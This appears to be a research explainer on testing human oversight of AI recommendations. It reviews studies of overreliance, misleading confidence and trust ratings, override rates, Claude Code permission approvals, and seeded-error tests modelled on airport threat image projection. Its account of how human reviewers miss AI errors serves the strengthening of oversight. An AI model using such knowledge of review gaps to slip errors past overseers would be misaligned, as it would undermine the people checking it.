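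The three views can classify the same decision quite differently. The table applies them to A's 100 cases.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | A's cases | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 70 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 6 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial overreliance |
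| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 4 | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 16 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2 | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental overreliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 2 | Overreliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |

A has four cases of overreliance under the traditional view, two under the appropriateness view and eight under the dominance view. Six of those eight count as beneficial because A switched from a wrong answer to a right one. A reader who saw only the word "overreliance" in three abstracts could easily think the studies disagreed about A's behaviour.

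Seven of the 22 studies reported that some intervention improved appropriate reliance, five reported that one made it worse, and six reported no clear effect. The interventions and tasks differed, but some of this disagreement may come from the measures. Raees and Papangelis also found that 20 of the studies used a two-step design, in which participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's recommendation, and that 20 recruited mainly people without relevant expertise. These results may not show how a trained officer responds to a recommendation she sees straight away.

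### Good decisions with bad outcomes

All the measures so far judge a decision by whether the output turned out to be right. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) calls this outcome-graded reliance and gives an example of how it can mislead. Two people with identical loan applications receive the same AI prediction, but one repays and the other defaults. A loan officer who accepts both predictions is counted as relying appropriately in one case and overrelying in the other, even though the officer had the same information in both.

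The housing officer might also reject a wrong recommendation for a bad reason, and the rejection would still count as appropriate. She might have misread a bank statement, or she might reject every fifth file to look diligent. A large enough sample helps expose the habit of rejecting every fifth file, because she will reject right and wrong recommendations at the same rate and her d′ will be near zero. It is less useful for detecting bad reasons that happen to be linked to the tool's errors.

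*In Search of Verifiability* instead recommends strategy-graded reliance, which counts accepting an answer as appropriate if the AI is expected to do better than the person. If the AI is right 99.999 per cent of the time and the person 60 per cent, someone who is unsure should accept its answer, even if it later proves wrong. This is a fair way to judge an individual choice but less useful for testing oversight. If a tool is better than an officer on average and she cannot spot its errors, accepting every answer is appropriate by this standard, even though she would catch none of the errors.

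In tasks with more than two possible answers, people can also reject wrong output and still make the wrong decision. The same paper gives a hypothetical example of two people who sort images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right 10 per cent of the time. Both can always tell when the AI is right, and they decide for themselves when it is wrong. One is 80 per cent accurate alone and the other 50 per cent. Both rely on the AI almost perfectly, but the first ends up 82 per cent accurate and the second 55 per cent. An officer who correctly rejects the tool's figure for a rent subsidy may also replace it with another wrong figure, so researchers need to record final accuracy as well as reliance.

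### Answers that are not simply right or wrong

When advice is numerical, researchers have to decide how far someone must move towards it before the change counts as reliance. If an officer estimates an applicant's monthly income at £1,000, sees the tool's estimate of £2,000 and settles on £1,300, her weight of advice is 0.3. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) applied Schemmer and colleagues' measures to estimates of this kind by setting a threshold, and reported results for several thresholds, including 0.01, 0.5 and 0.99. The officer's change counts as reliance at a threshold of 0.01, but not at 0.5 or 0.99.

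Many of the tasks people now give AI systems, such as drafting a letter or planning a project, may have no single right answer. Raees and Papangelis note that existing measures come mostly from classification tasks and that researchers have barely explored alternatives for generative AI. If an officer accepts a draft letter with nine good sentences and one false one, her decision can't be classed simply as overreliance or as appropriate reliance. Her managers could score each factual claim separately, but those scores would not cover the letter's tone or omissions.

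*Offloading Score* (2026) measures reliance in open-ended work by comparing what people did with how they might have done the work without AI. It sets the limit for overreliance at the point where users' scores on comprehension questions fall too low. Its measure of reliance correlated weakly with understanding (r = −.145), though slightly more strongly than other measures did. Some people relied heavily on the AI and still understood the work well, apparently because they were using it to learn, so a limit that suits most users would wrongly classify them as overreliant.

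When nobody can establish the right answer, evaluators can still examine the grounds for accepting a recommendation. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) proposes certificates based on testing a recommendation in different contexts. It leaves open whether a good certificate should lead people to accept the recommendation or mainly help them decide what to check. That may depend on how serious and reversible the decision is and how much work checking takes.

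## Do self-reports mislead evaluations of oversight?

Researchers who measure appropriate reliance usually also ask people for their opinions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* covers 22 experiments, 20 of which collected ratings of things like confidence, trust or usefulness alongside behavioural data. A workplace may have only the ratings, because nobody has worked out which of the system's outputs were right.

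Suppose the housing officer's managers have to report on whether her team's checks are working, with only a staff survey to go on. They could take an officer's stated distrust of the tool as proof that she scrutinises its recommendations. They could assume that officers who feel sure of their decisions have caught the tool's errors. If they are choosing between two designs for the officers' screen, they could pick the higher-rated one and expect officers to check better with it.

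### Confidence in faulty code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people oversee an AI coding agent. Their 36 participants, most of whom rated their own Python skills as intermediate, each completed six short programming tasks with the agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed the automatic checks in two others. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect that the checks did not catch.

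Participants could move on only once their code passed the checks, but the researchers had warned them that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent. In one task, the code had to add up members' charges and refunds, and the silent defect was that it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the task's own example might not expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

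Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39 per cent. After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the code met all the requirements. For 34 of the 43 defects they missed, they gave a 4 or a 5. Average confidence was about 4.25 when they had resolved the defect and 4.05 when they had not, a difference far too small to help a manager pick out the faulty code.

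Confidence was also a poor guide to which tasks were hard. In a scheduling task where average confidence was 4.08, only 1 of 12 people resolved the defect. In the task with the lowest average confidence, 3.83, half did. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their code had performed. The share of silent defects resolved then rose from 28 to 51 per cent, but average confidence hardly changed (4.17 before and 4.09 after). Beginners resolved 17 per cent of the defects and advanced programmers 57 per cent, but the less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident.

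Time was more informative. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone on repairing the code, so this doesn't show that five more minutes of checking would have helped the others find the defect. Comparing average times between tasks can also mislead. The billing task had the highest success rate (75 per cent) but the shortest average time (6.1 minutes).

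In 65 of the 71 cases where participants missed a defect, they had gone beyond the automatic checks, and could have truthfully said yes if a survey had asked "Did you check the code?" But in 23 of those 65 cases they did something generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 35 cases they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, though in five of these they didn't realise what it meant, and in four more they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

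Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, report similar overconfidence in a task where people had to judge code but not repair it. They showed 86 Python programmers AI-written assertions, which are lines of code stating what must be true of a program's result. The programmers recognised 74 per cent of the correct assertions but only 49 per cent of the incorrect ones. This gives a d′ of about 0.6, meaning they could tell the two apart, but not well. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether or not the assertion was correct, and whether or not they had judged it correctly.

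Some assertions came with a comment in plain English. Comments that left out part of what the assertion required raised average confidence to 4.25, from 3.99 with no comment. Accuracy was 54 per cent with these comments and 63 per cent with none. That difference may be due to chance, but the programmers were significantly less accurate with incomplete comments than with exact ones. Exact comments did not make them significantly more accurate than no comment.

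### Ratings of thoroughness

Self-reports were more useful when Dissanayake and colleagues asked participants how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions. These ratings averaged 4.14 when participants caught a silent defect and 3.49 when they missed one. The 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they caught the defect. Ten of them rated their checking higher on that task, and only one rated it lower.

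Participants also tended to rate themselves as more thorough on tasks where they spent more time, or ran the code more often, than they usually did. But participants who generally gave themselves high ratings did not measurably check more than those who gave themselves low ones.

People probably use the scale differently. One officer may give herself a 5 every week out of habit, while a colleague with higher standards usually gives herself a 3. If the colleague reports a 4 this week, she has probably checked more than she normally does, but she did not necessarily check less than the officer who reported a 5. Managers could therefore learn much more by comparing each officer's rating with her own earlier ones than by ranking the officers against each other.

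Both halves of this result call for caution. With 36 people, a correlation between individuals must reach about .33 to be statistically significant, so the experiment could have missed a modest link. Participants also rated themselves at the end of each task, when anyone who had just found a bug had good reason to feel thorough, so the ratings may partly reflect the discovery rather than the effort that led to it. The officers might also answer less frankly than laboratory volunteers if they knew a low rating would bring an inspection.

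### Scepticism and scrutiny

Neither programming experiment measured distrust. A programmer can distrust an agent and still be confident in the finished code because she believes her checks caught its mistakes. The results therefore show that confidence is a poor sign of success, but they don't show that people who distrust an AI system fail to check it.

Some of the interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues are more relevant to the question. One participant described becoming suspicious of the agent's later output after noticing an obvious error, and another said that an earlier failure had made them check more thoroughly. But participants caught 39 per cent of silent defects before seeing a visible failure and 40 per cent afterwards, which suggests that visible failures did not generally have this effect. Timing may have mattered, since participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that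 came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed a task with correct code in between. Suspicion may fade after a single success, but the 1 in 11 figure comes from just six people.

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that scepticism and scrutiny go together. Each of the 800 participants read one AI explanation of a moral judgement about a picture and a short text. Some explanations were sound, while others left out an important step, contradicted themselves or included a made-up detail. Participants said whether the explanation contained an error, how far they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements. Those who reported less trust were more likely to report an error (r = −.45).

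This fairly strong link supports managers' expectation that a sceptical officer will be a careful one. But participants answered the question about errors first, and someone who has just found an error has a reason to report less trust. People who disagreed with the verdict also reported more errors, even in sound explanations, which had none. Part of the link may therefore reflect a readiness to object rather than an ability to spot mistakes. An officer who objects to everything will look vigilant both in a survey and in the record of overruled recommendations.

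The same experiment shows that trust ratings can stay the same while scrutiny changes. The researchers worded some explanations confidently, with phrases such as "without doubt", and others more neutrally. With confident wording, the odds of someone reporting an error were about 39 per cent lower, but trust and agreement hardly differed. If an update made the housing tool sound more certain, trust surveys before and after it might not reveal that officers were questioning its reasoning less.

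### Designs that people like

Researchers have often judged AI explanations by asking people whether they trust or like them. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested this practice with photographs of meals. A simulated AI system judged whether each meal's fat content was above a certain percentage and was right 75 per cent of the time. It explained its answers in two ways, by listing the main ingredients it had recognised and by showing four meals it had classed as similar.

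In one experiment, 183 people predicted what an AI would decide about the fat content of meals. This is a proxy task, a simpler exercise that researchers use in place of the real decision. In another, people judged the fat content themselves with the AI's help, and 65 of them saw both kinds of explanation, example meals and ingredient lists. In the proxy task, 58 per cent trusted the AI with example meals more, but in the real task 65 per cent trusted the one with ingredient lists more. Someone who used the proxy task's ratings to choose a design would have chosen the one that most people trusted less in the real task.

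The design with example meals would also have been the better choice for catching errors. When the AI was wrong in the real task, people gave the right answer 63 per cent of the time with example meals and 48 per cent with ingredient lists. When the AI was right, the two designs did not differ significantly (78 and 81 per cent). These figures give a d′ of about 1.1 with example meals and 0.8 with ingredient lists, so people were better able to tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones with the design they trusted less. The researchers suggest that people found the ingredient lists harder to evaluate and simply accepted the AI's answer.

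Trust ratings were a good guide to whether the AI should explain its answers at all, but a misleading guide to which explanation it should use. People trusted the AI more when it gave some explanation than when it gave none (3.56 against 3.17 out of 5), and they were also more accurate (74 against 68 per cent).

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) examined three "cognitive forcing functions", designs that make people think before they accept advice. Their 199 participants looked at meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. Some saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to ask, wait 30 seconds or choose an answer before seeing them.

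When the AI identified the wrong ingredient, people who had seen its suggestion straight away followed it 64 per cent of the time and found the right ingredient 8 per cent of the time. With the forcing designs, people followed it 48 per cent of the time and found the right ingredient 27 per cent of the time. People who had no AI found the right ingredient in 49 per cent of these cases. Across all the meals, including those where the AI was right, the forcing designs made no significant difference to performance.

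The abstract says that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, but the averages support this only weakly. Participants found the forcing designs significantly more complex, but the drops in trust (from 3.91 to 3.72 out of 5) and in willingness to use the system often (from 3.78 to 3.62) could be due to chance. Among people who enjoy effortful thinking, both drops were significant, and the forcing designs also clearly reduced overreliance. Among the others, average trust was 3.93 with both kinds of design.

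Participants who trusted the AI more tended to do worse when its suggestions were wrong. A manager would therefore have been misled by treating high trust as a sign of good design, but could have used it as a warning of overreliance.

### Explanations that raise trust

More recent experiments with language models show that an explanation can make people trust an AI system more without helping them tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 people check answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. The answers covered details such as where a study took place and what it found, and three in ten were wrong. One group could consult the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an AI-written explanation of the answer.

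The last three rows of the table are estimates calculated from the published averages.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI's answers, from 1 to 7 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Usefulness of the supporting information, from 1 to 5 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
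| Wrong answers accepted | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| d′ | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

People who saw AI explanations trusted the answers most and accepted more than twice as many wrong ones as people with the full article. They were about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones, or slightly worse, so the explanations mainly made them more willing to accept answers. Overall accuracy and confidence did not differ significantly between the groups. If the managers had compared only accuracy and confidence, they would have missed the rise in accepted errors.

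Participants had some reason to trust the explanations, because the researchers had told them that a different AI would check each answer and say whether it was correct. In fact, the researchers had instructed that AI to justify the answer, though it sometimes argued against wrong answers anyway. The usefulness ratings were also fair in one respect, since people with explanations worked much faster and reported a lower workload than people with the full article.

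In this experiment, stated trust was a good guide to reliance. People who said they trusted the AI more also accepted more of its answers (r = .57). The correlation is probably weaker among people using the same design, because this figure combines three groups that differed in both trust and reliance. A survey could therefore have shown that people given explanations relied on the AI more, but not that most of the extra reliance was on wrong answers.

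Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether seeing arguments for and against an AI's answer would help people judge it. They gave high school graduates difficult exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with AI answers that were wrong half the time. Each group of 25 saw a different kind of support. People who saw only an argument for the answer called it helpful in 83 per cent of cases, and accepted 74 per cent of right answers and 58 per cent of wrong ones. Those who saw arguments for and against called them helpful in 72 per cent of cases, and accepted 68 per cent of right answers and 47 per cent of wrong ones.

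In Palod and colleagues' study, people who read the raw text the model had produced while working on the problem told right answers from wrong ones about as well as people given two-sided explanations, although the paper concludes that only the two-sided explanations improved discrimination. The raw-text group accepted 75 per cent of right answers and 54 per cent of wrong ones, a d′ of about 0.57, compared with 0.54 for two-sided explanations and 0.16 for the answer alone. Yet people found the raw text the least helpful kind of support, at 57 per cent. They were asked whether it helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, not whether it helped them catch errors, so their answers may have been accurate. The groups were small, and chance could explain the difference between 58 and 47 per cent.

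Support for users can help them tell right answers from wrong ones. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), adding sources to a language model's answers reduced reliance on wrong answers and increased reliance on right ones. According to the paper, junk sources or broken links would presumably not help.

### What only people can report

Behavioural records are also incomplete, because they don't show why people acted as they did. Suppose the housing tool's log shows that an officer opened no applicants' accounts in October. She may have had no time, not known how to read a bank statement, or thought that a supervisor checked every refusal after her. More staff would help with the first problem and training with the second, but the log would look the same in all three cases.

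Participants interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues gave reasons of this kind. One put in less effort because the tasks "felt low stakes". Another understood what the code should produce but not how all of it worked, so they accepted it and ran the tests. In earlier interviews about everyday AI use, one person knew they were not checking and blamed a lack of discipline, while another said that when busy they might not even notice they were not checking. Self-reports should therefore reveal deliberate shortcuts better than unnoticed ones.

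Self-reports can also explain disuse. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), a study of AI answers drawn from retrieved documents, people's trust did not always match the quality of the answers. Their written comments helped explain why, as some dismissed or overlooked the explanations because they felt they already knew the topic. A log could show that someone ignored an explanation, but not that they thought it unnecessary.

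Pressure on workers is also hard to detect from a log. Clerks in Poland's labour offices rarely overrode the profiles, which could reflect either agreement with them or fear of supervisors. In Allegheny County, the pressure on child welfare workers emerged only in interviews.

Stated distrust can be valuable evidence about a system even when it is weak evidence of how carefully the person checks its output. If the housing officer says that the tool misreads the income of self-employed applicants, her managers can check fifty of those files to find out. She may be right about the tool and still confirm its refusals without reviewing them. If her managers use her complaint only to judge how vigilant she is, they could miss a real fault.

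Low ratings of a design also deserve attention. A screen that makes officers wait 30 seconds for each recommendation may reduce overreliance in an experiment but fail in an office where people find ways around it. Asking officers whether they would willingly use the screen is a sensible way to anticipate this.

People's accounts of their own behaviour still have the limits that Nisbett and Wilson described, and asking for these accounts can change the behaviour. When Buçinca and colleagues had 11 people think aloud while judging the fat content of meals, eight preferred the example meals, as most people had in the proxy task. The researchers suspect that participants studied the AI's explanations more closely because they were talking about them.

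Activity data also need interpretation, because careful reading can look like idleness. In the programming experiment, people spent 62 per cent of the time not typing on tasks where they resolved the silent defect, compared with 43 per cent on tasks where they missed it. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish success from failure.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

A survey misleads when managers use it to support a claim about something it did not measure. The table lists the claims each kind of evidence can reasonably support.

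| Evidence | Claim it can support | Claim that needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trust or distrust | What people think of the system and which faults they suspect | They examine its output closely |
| Confidence | How sure people feel about a decision | The decision is right |
| Rated thoroughness | Someone probably checked more or less than usual | One person checks more than another, or the checks could have exposed the error |
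| Ratings of a design | People find it easy, useful or tolerable | It helps them tell right output from wrong |
| Interviews and comments | Possible reasons for relying on, ignoring or overruling the system | How common those reasons are, or whether they caused the behaviour |
| Activity logs | What people opened and how long they took | They understood what they saw |
| Decisions on cases with known answers | How often people accept right and wrong output in those cases | Why they do so |

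Conflicts between these kinds of evidence can help explain why oversight is failing. If an officer says she distrusts the tool but the log shows she never opens the accounts, her managers have a reason to ask about her workload. If she opens every account, feels confident and still misses most of the errors, more time is unlikely to help, and she may need to learn to recognize wrong refusals.

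## How can human oversight be tested in real use?

The housing officer's managers can use the tool's log to work out her override rate (the share of recommendations she overrules), how long each file stayed open and whether she looked at the applicant's accounts. But to learn how many errors she catches, they have to re-examine finished cases or plant errors.

### Override rates

The officer overruled 4 of 200 recommendations, an override rate of 2 per cent. Perhaps the tool made four mistakes and she caught them all. Perhaps it made 20 and she caught four, or she overruled four correct recommendations and missed every mistake. The rate combines three unknown quantities:

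override rate = e × h + (1 − e) × f

Here e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, h is the share of wrong recommendations she overrules (her catch rate), and f is the share of right ones she overrules (her false-alarm rate).

Even a rough estimate of the tool's error rate makes the override rate more useful, because the share of errors that officers catch cannot exceed the override rate divided by the error rate. If 10 per cent of recommendations are wrong, an officer who overrules 2 per cent catches at most a fifth of the errors. Clerks in Poland's labour offices changed 0.58 per cent of the profiles their system produced. If only 3 per cent of those profiles were wrong, the clerks corrected at most 19 per cent of the errors.

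Managers can also compare officers if they assign files at random. If one officer overrules 2 per cent of recommendations and another overrules 8 per cent, a difference that persists over many files must come from the officers. Either the first is missing errors or the second is rejecting good recommendations, and reviewing the recommendations the second overruled would help show which.

Some of the largest published figures on human approval concern AI agents that write and run code. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests but reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents.

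Anthropic takes the 97 per cent approval rate as a sign that many people approve by reflex, but a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all commands, because most are harmless. Even the most important improvement reviewers could make, catching every dangerous command, would barely change the rate. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 commands are dangerous, and that users reject 3,000 in total, including 14 of the dangerous ones. If they rejected all 100 dangerous commands and otherwise behaved as before, the approval rate would fall only from 97.0 to 96.9 per cent.

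The rejected plans are also ambiguous, because people can turn down a plan when they prefer a different approach, even if they found no mistake in it.

Approval rates also leave out people who have stopped reviewing. According to Anthropic, 62 per cent of users have at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (instructions that run directly on the computer). A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses the checks. The approval rate does not include commands that run without a request. If the people who approved everything were the first to switch requests off, the rate could fall even as oversight disappeared.

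### Review time and opened evidence

Timestamps are most useful for showing that an officer did not read the evidence. If nobody can open and read a bank statement in under a minute, an officer who confirms a refusal after 20 seconds has not read the statement. But when a file stays open for ten minutes, the officer may be studying it or may be away from the desk. Once staff learn that managers are monitoring review times, they can also leave files open for longer without reading any more of them.

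A record of which documents an officer opened comes closer to measuring whether she checked. It would show whether she looked at the accounts behind every refusal of a self-employed applicant, but not whether she understood them. It would also miss a phone call to the applicant's accountant.

Records of chatbot conversations have the same gaps on a larger scale. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 pairs of chatbot answers and user replies. In 368,644 pairs, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that could in principle be checked. In 28.7 per cent of those, the user asked for grounds or confirmation ("Are you sure?") or disputed the answer, and in the rest the user carried on without doing either.

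People may have checked some of the 71.3 per cent of answers they were counted as accepting, because the records do not include clicks on sources or searches elsewhere. Someone who verified an answer on another website and then moved on counts as accepting it. The figure also leaves out cases where someone closed the chat to look up the answer, because Biswas and Lin could analyse only answers that received a reply.

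The 28.7 per cent figure may also make users seem more careful than they were. A person who asks "Are you sure?" is consulting the same system that made the claim, and the records don't show whether the check exposed an error. Biswas and Lin used a language model to classify the replies. A human coder agreed with about nine in ten of the cases the model had labelled as checking or challenging, but nobody measured how many such cases the model had missed. Users had also chosen to share many of the conversations publicly, and those may not be typical.

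About 32 per cent of the answers that people could have checked appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3 per cent contained a written web address. When people rarely open sources, it can therefore be because they were given few.

### Appeals and audits

Later corrections can help show whether decisions were right. If an appeal panel reverses a refusal, the officer may have missed an error. But this evidence is available only when applicants have the time and confidence to appeal. Hardly anyone appeals against a decision to grant support, so wrong approvals stay hidden. A panel may also reverse a sound decision because the applicant has sent in new documents.

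A random audit avoids most of this selection. Suppose that ten officers handle 2,000 files in a month and overrule the tool 40 times. A senior colleague re-examines all 40 files and finds that 30 of the overrides corrected a real error. She also re-examines 400 of the 1,960 accepted recommendations, chosen at random, and finds that 8 were wrong. This 2 per cent error rate implies about 39 missed errors among all the accepted files. The office therefore caught 30 of about 69 errors, a catch rate of about 43 per cent.

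The estimate is rough even after 440 re-examinations. Eight errors in 400 files are compatible with a true rate between about 0.9 and 3.9 per cent, so the catch rate could be from 28 to 64 per cent. The auditor can also make mistakes, especially if she sees the tool's recommendation first, so she should decide each case without seeing it. If two auditors working separately disagree, the file probably has no clear right answer and shouldn't count as an error.

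Audits find actual errors, including kinds nobody expected. But when errors are rare, auditors spend most of their time on files that have none.

### A seeded-error test, step by step

Testing takes much less work when the errors are planted, because the correct answers are already known. Airports have done this for years using threat image projection. The X-ray machine inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. Asking people how much they trust a system would be a poor substitute for such a test. In the baggage experiment by Chavaillaz and colleagues, certified screeners and students gave a diagnostic aid similar trust ratings, but the screeners followed it more often.

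In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues examined four years of such data from a European airport, covering 728 screeners and about 1.2 million projected images. Their results and other studies suggest how the housing office could run its own test.

The managers first choose errors that would do harm if officers missed them. Appeals and audits are good sources. The tool might overlook a self-employed applicant's expenses, rely on an expired tenancy agreement or mix up two people with the same name. The set should include wrong approvals as well as wrong refusals. Before the test begins, the managers write down what counts as catching an error, so that an officer who rejects a faulty recommendation because she misread the file doesn't get credit.

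The planted errors have to be about as hard to spot as the real ones. If the managers copy only errors that officers have caught, the test will be too easy, so they should include errors that audits uncovered. For AI agents that carry out long tasks, the timing of the error matters too. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used an AI model to trace the errors in 95 failed runs. The typical error entered less than a fifth of the way through, and in 72 per cent of the runs the record contained evidence against the error before the failure. A realistic test would therefore include an early false assumption and leave evidence against it for the reviewer to find, rather than end with an obviously destructive command.

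A test that ranks officers may need a different mix of easy and hard cases from one that estimates how many real errors they catch. At Buser and colleagues' airport, the average catch rate rose over the four years, and screeners became harder to tell apart as more of them approached a perfect score. The researchers advise replacing easy images when the average nears 90 per cent. This improves the ranking, but if most real threats are easy to see, a test made up of difficult images will underestimate how many threats screeners catch.

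Hiding the errors among normal work takes some care. The housing office could copy closed files, change the names and figures, and place them at random points in the queue, including late on a Thursday afternoon. Someone who did not prepare the copies should check whether they stand out. Buser and colleagues cite a study in which screeners judged about a third of projected images unrealistic. QinetiQ reviews the quality of new image libraries for Britain's aviation regulator and transport ministry, according to the company's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*.

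No applicant should suffer because of the test. A planted file should belong to a fictional person, and the computer system should stop the decision before it leads to a letter or a payment. At airports, for example, when a screener reports a projected weapon, the machine reveals that it was a test, and the screener inspects the bag again without the projected image. Staff should know that tests take place, as the airport's screeners did, but not which files are tests.

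The managers should also plant files with correct recommendations that look just as doubtful, and count how often officers wrongly overrule them. With these false alarms as well as the catches, they can use signal detection theory to separate skill at spotting errors from general suspicion. Projecting images of weapons into real bags doesn't give a reliable count of false alarms. The airport's machines counted how many other bags screeners rejected, but many of those bags contained other banned items, such as large bottles of liquid, so rejecting them wasn't a mistake.

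Officers should get feedback soon after each planted file, with an explanation of what the tool got wrong. But feedback can mislead them if they come to think every error is a test. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only as projected images may assume a bag is safe once the machine indicates no image was present. Airports therefore also run covert tests, in which people try to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

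These covert tests show how well scores on planted errors predict performance on real ones. In almost 1,200 of them, screeners found 79 per cent of the items. For each standard deviation increase in a screener's score on projected images, the odds of finding the real item in a covert test were nearly 50 per cent higher. But the catch rate was higher overall for projected images, so a screener who catches 90 per cent of them will probably catch a smaller share of real weapons. The housing office could make a similar check by comparing its results on planted files with what its audits find.

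### How many errors a test needs

For a catch rate p and a margin of error m, the usual formula for a 95 per cent interval gives the number of errors needed:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

The number of errors needed to estimate the catch rate is largest when the rate is 50 per cent. Estimating a rate near 50 per cent to within 10 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, takes 1.96² × .25 / .01, or about 96 errors. If the tool is wrong in 2 per cent of files, it will take about 4,800 files to find 96 real errors.

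| Margin of error | Errors needed | Ordinary files, if 2% contain a real error | Files, if 5% contain a planted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 43 | 2,150 | 860 |
| 10 points | 96 | 4,800 | 1,920 |
| 5 points | 384 | 19,200 | 7,680 |

At 200 files a month, the officer would need two years to encounter 96 real errors, and someone would have to re-examine all 4,800 files to identify them. If one file in twenty contained a planted error, she would encounter 96 planted errors in under ten months, and ten officers together would encounter that many in one month.

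One month of planted errors would give a reasonable estimate of the office's catch rate, but not of any single officer's. Each officer would have seen about ten of them, so one who caught five could have a true catch rate anywhere from 24 to 76 per cent.

The 96 errors also have to be independent. Suppose the managers write only 8 different errors and use each one 12 times with small changes. If the results for different versions of the same error correlate at .1, the test is only as precise as one with 96 / (1 + 11 × .1), or about 46, independent errors, and the margin of error grows from 10 to about 14.5 points.

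Ranking officers takes even more data. Buser and colleagues calculated how many projected images each screener had to see for the scores to reach a given reliability (the share of their variance that isn't noise). The average was 125 images for a reliability of .70, 214 for .80 and 481 for .90. They consider .70 enough for comparing groups, but recommend at least .80, and ideally more than .90, when a score has consequences for the person, such as compulsory retraining. The screeners saw an average of 345 images every six months. The housing officer, seeing ten planted errors a month, would need about a year to see 125.

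These figures depend on how much the people being compared differ in skill. In the airport's first six months of data, 93 images were enough for a reliability of .70. In the last six months, when nearly everyone scored well, it took 189. An office whose officers differ greatly in skill could manage with fewer.

### Why frequent tests change what they measure

Planting many errors shortens a test but can make reviewers more alert than usual. People searching for something miss it more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect, and planting makes errors less rare. If the housing tool is wrong in 2 per cent of files and the managers plant an error in one file in twenty, the officers will face a wrong recommendation in about 7 per cent of files.

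Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, measured this effect with 102 students who looked for a letter T among shapes resembling an L. In the ordinary version of the task, 10 per cent of 250 displays contained a T. The other version added 50 displays with feedback. For about half the students, these were scattered through the task and all contained a T, which raised the overall share of displays with a T to 25 per cent. For the rest, they came as a block in the middle, and half contained a T.

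Both arrangements helped the students find more of the Ts in the original 250 displays, with hardly any false alarms. The students also searched longer before giving up on displays without a T, averaging about 3.0 seconds instead of 2.8. A later experiment suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, not from the feedback alone.

The improvement was also narrow. When students had to look for both Ts and Os, they improved mainly on whichever letter appeared more often in the added displays. Eye tracking indicated that the added displays drew students' attention towards shapes resembling that letter but didn't make them inspect more items. If the housing office planted only income errors, its officers might get better at spotting these but not at noticing an expired tenancy agreement. Searching for letters is much simpler than judging an application, though, so the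 size of the effect in an office is uncertain.

The extra alertness that planted errors cause is a problem mainly for short tests. If an office plants errors for a fortnight and finds a catch rate of 60 per cent, the rate may well be lower for the rest of the year. An office that plants errors permanently, as airports do, has less of this problem because the extra alertness has become part of its normal oversight. Managers could measure the effect by giving randomly chosen officers more planted errors than others for a few months and comparing how many real errors each group catches.

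### A seeded test of command approvals

Anthropic ran a test of this kind with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks with its agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

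Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the dangerous command, with a margin of error of 2 percentage points. About 17 per cent refused when it came early in a session, compared with about 5 per cent when it came after 50 or more other requests. Each tester met only one dangerous command, so this compares different people, and those who had long sessions may have differed in other ways. For the same reason, the test measures the group's performance but can't identify a careful or careless individual.

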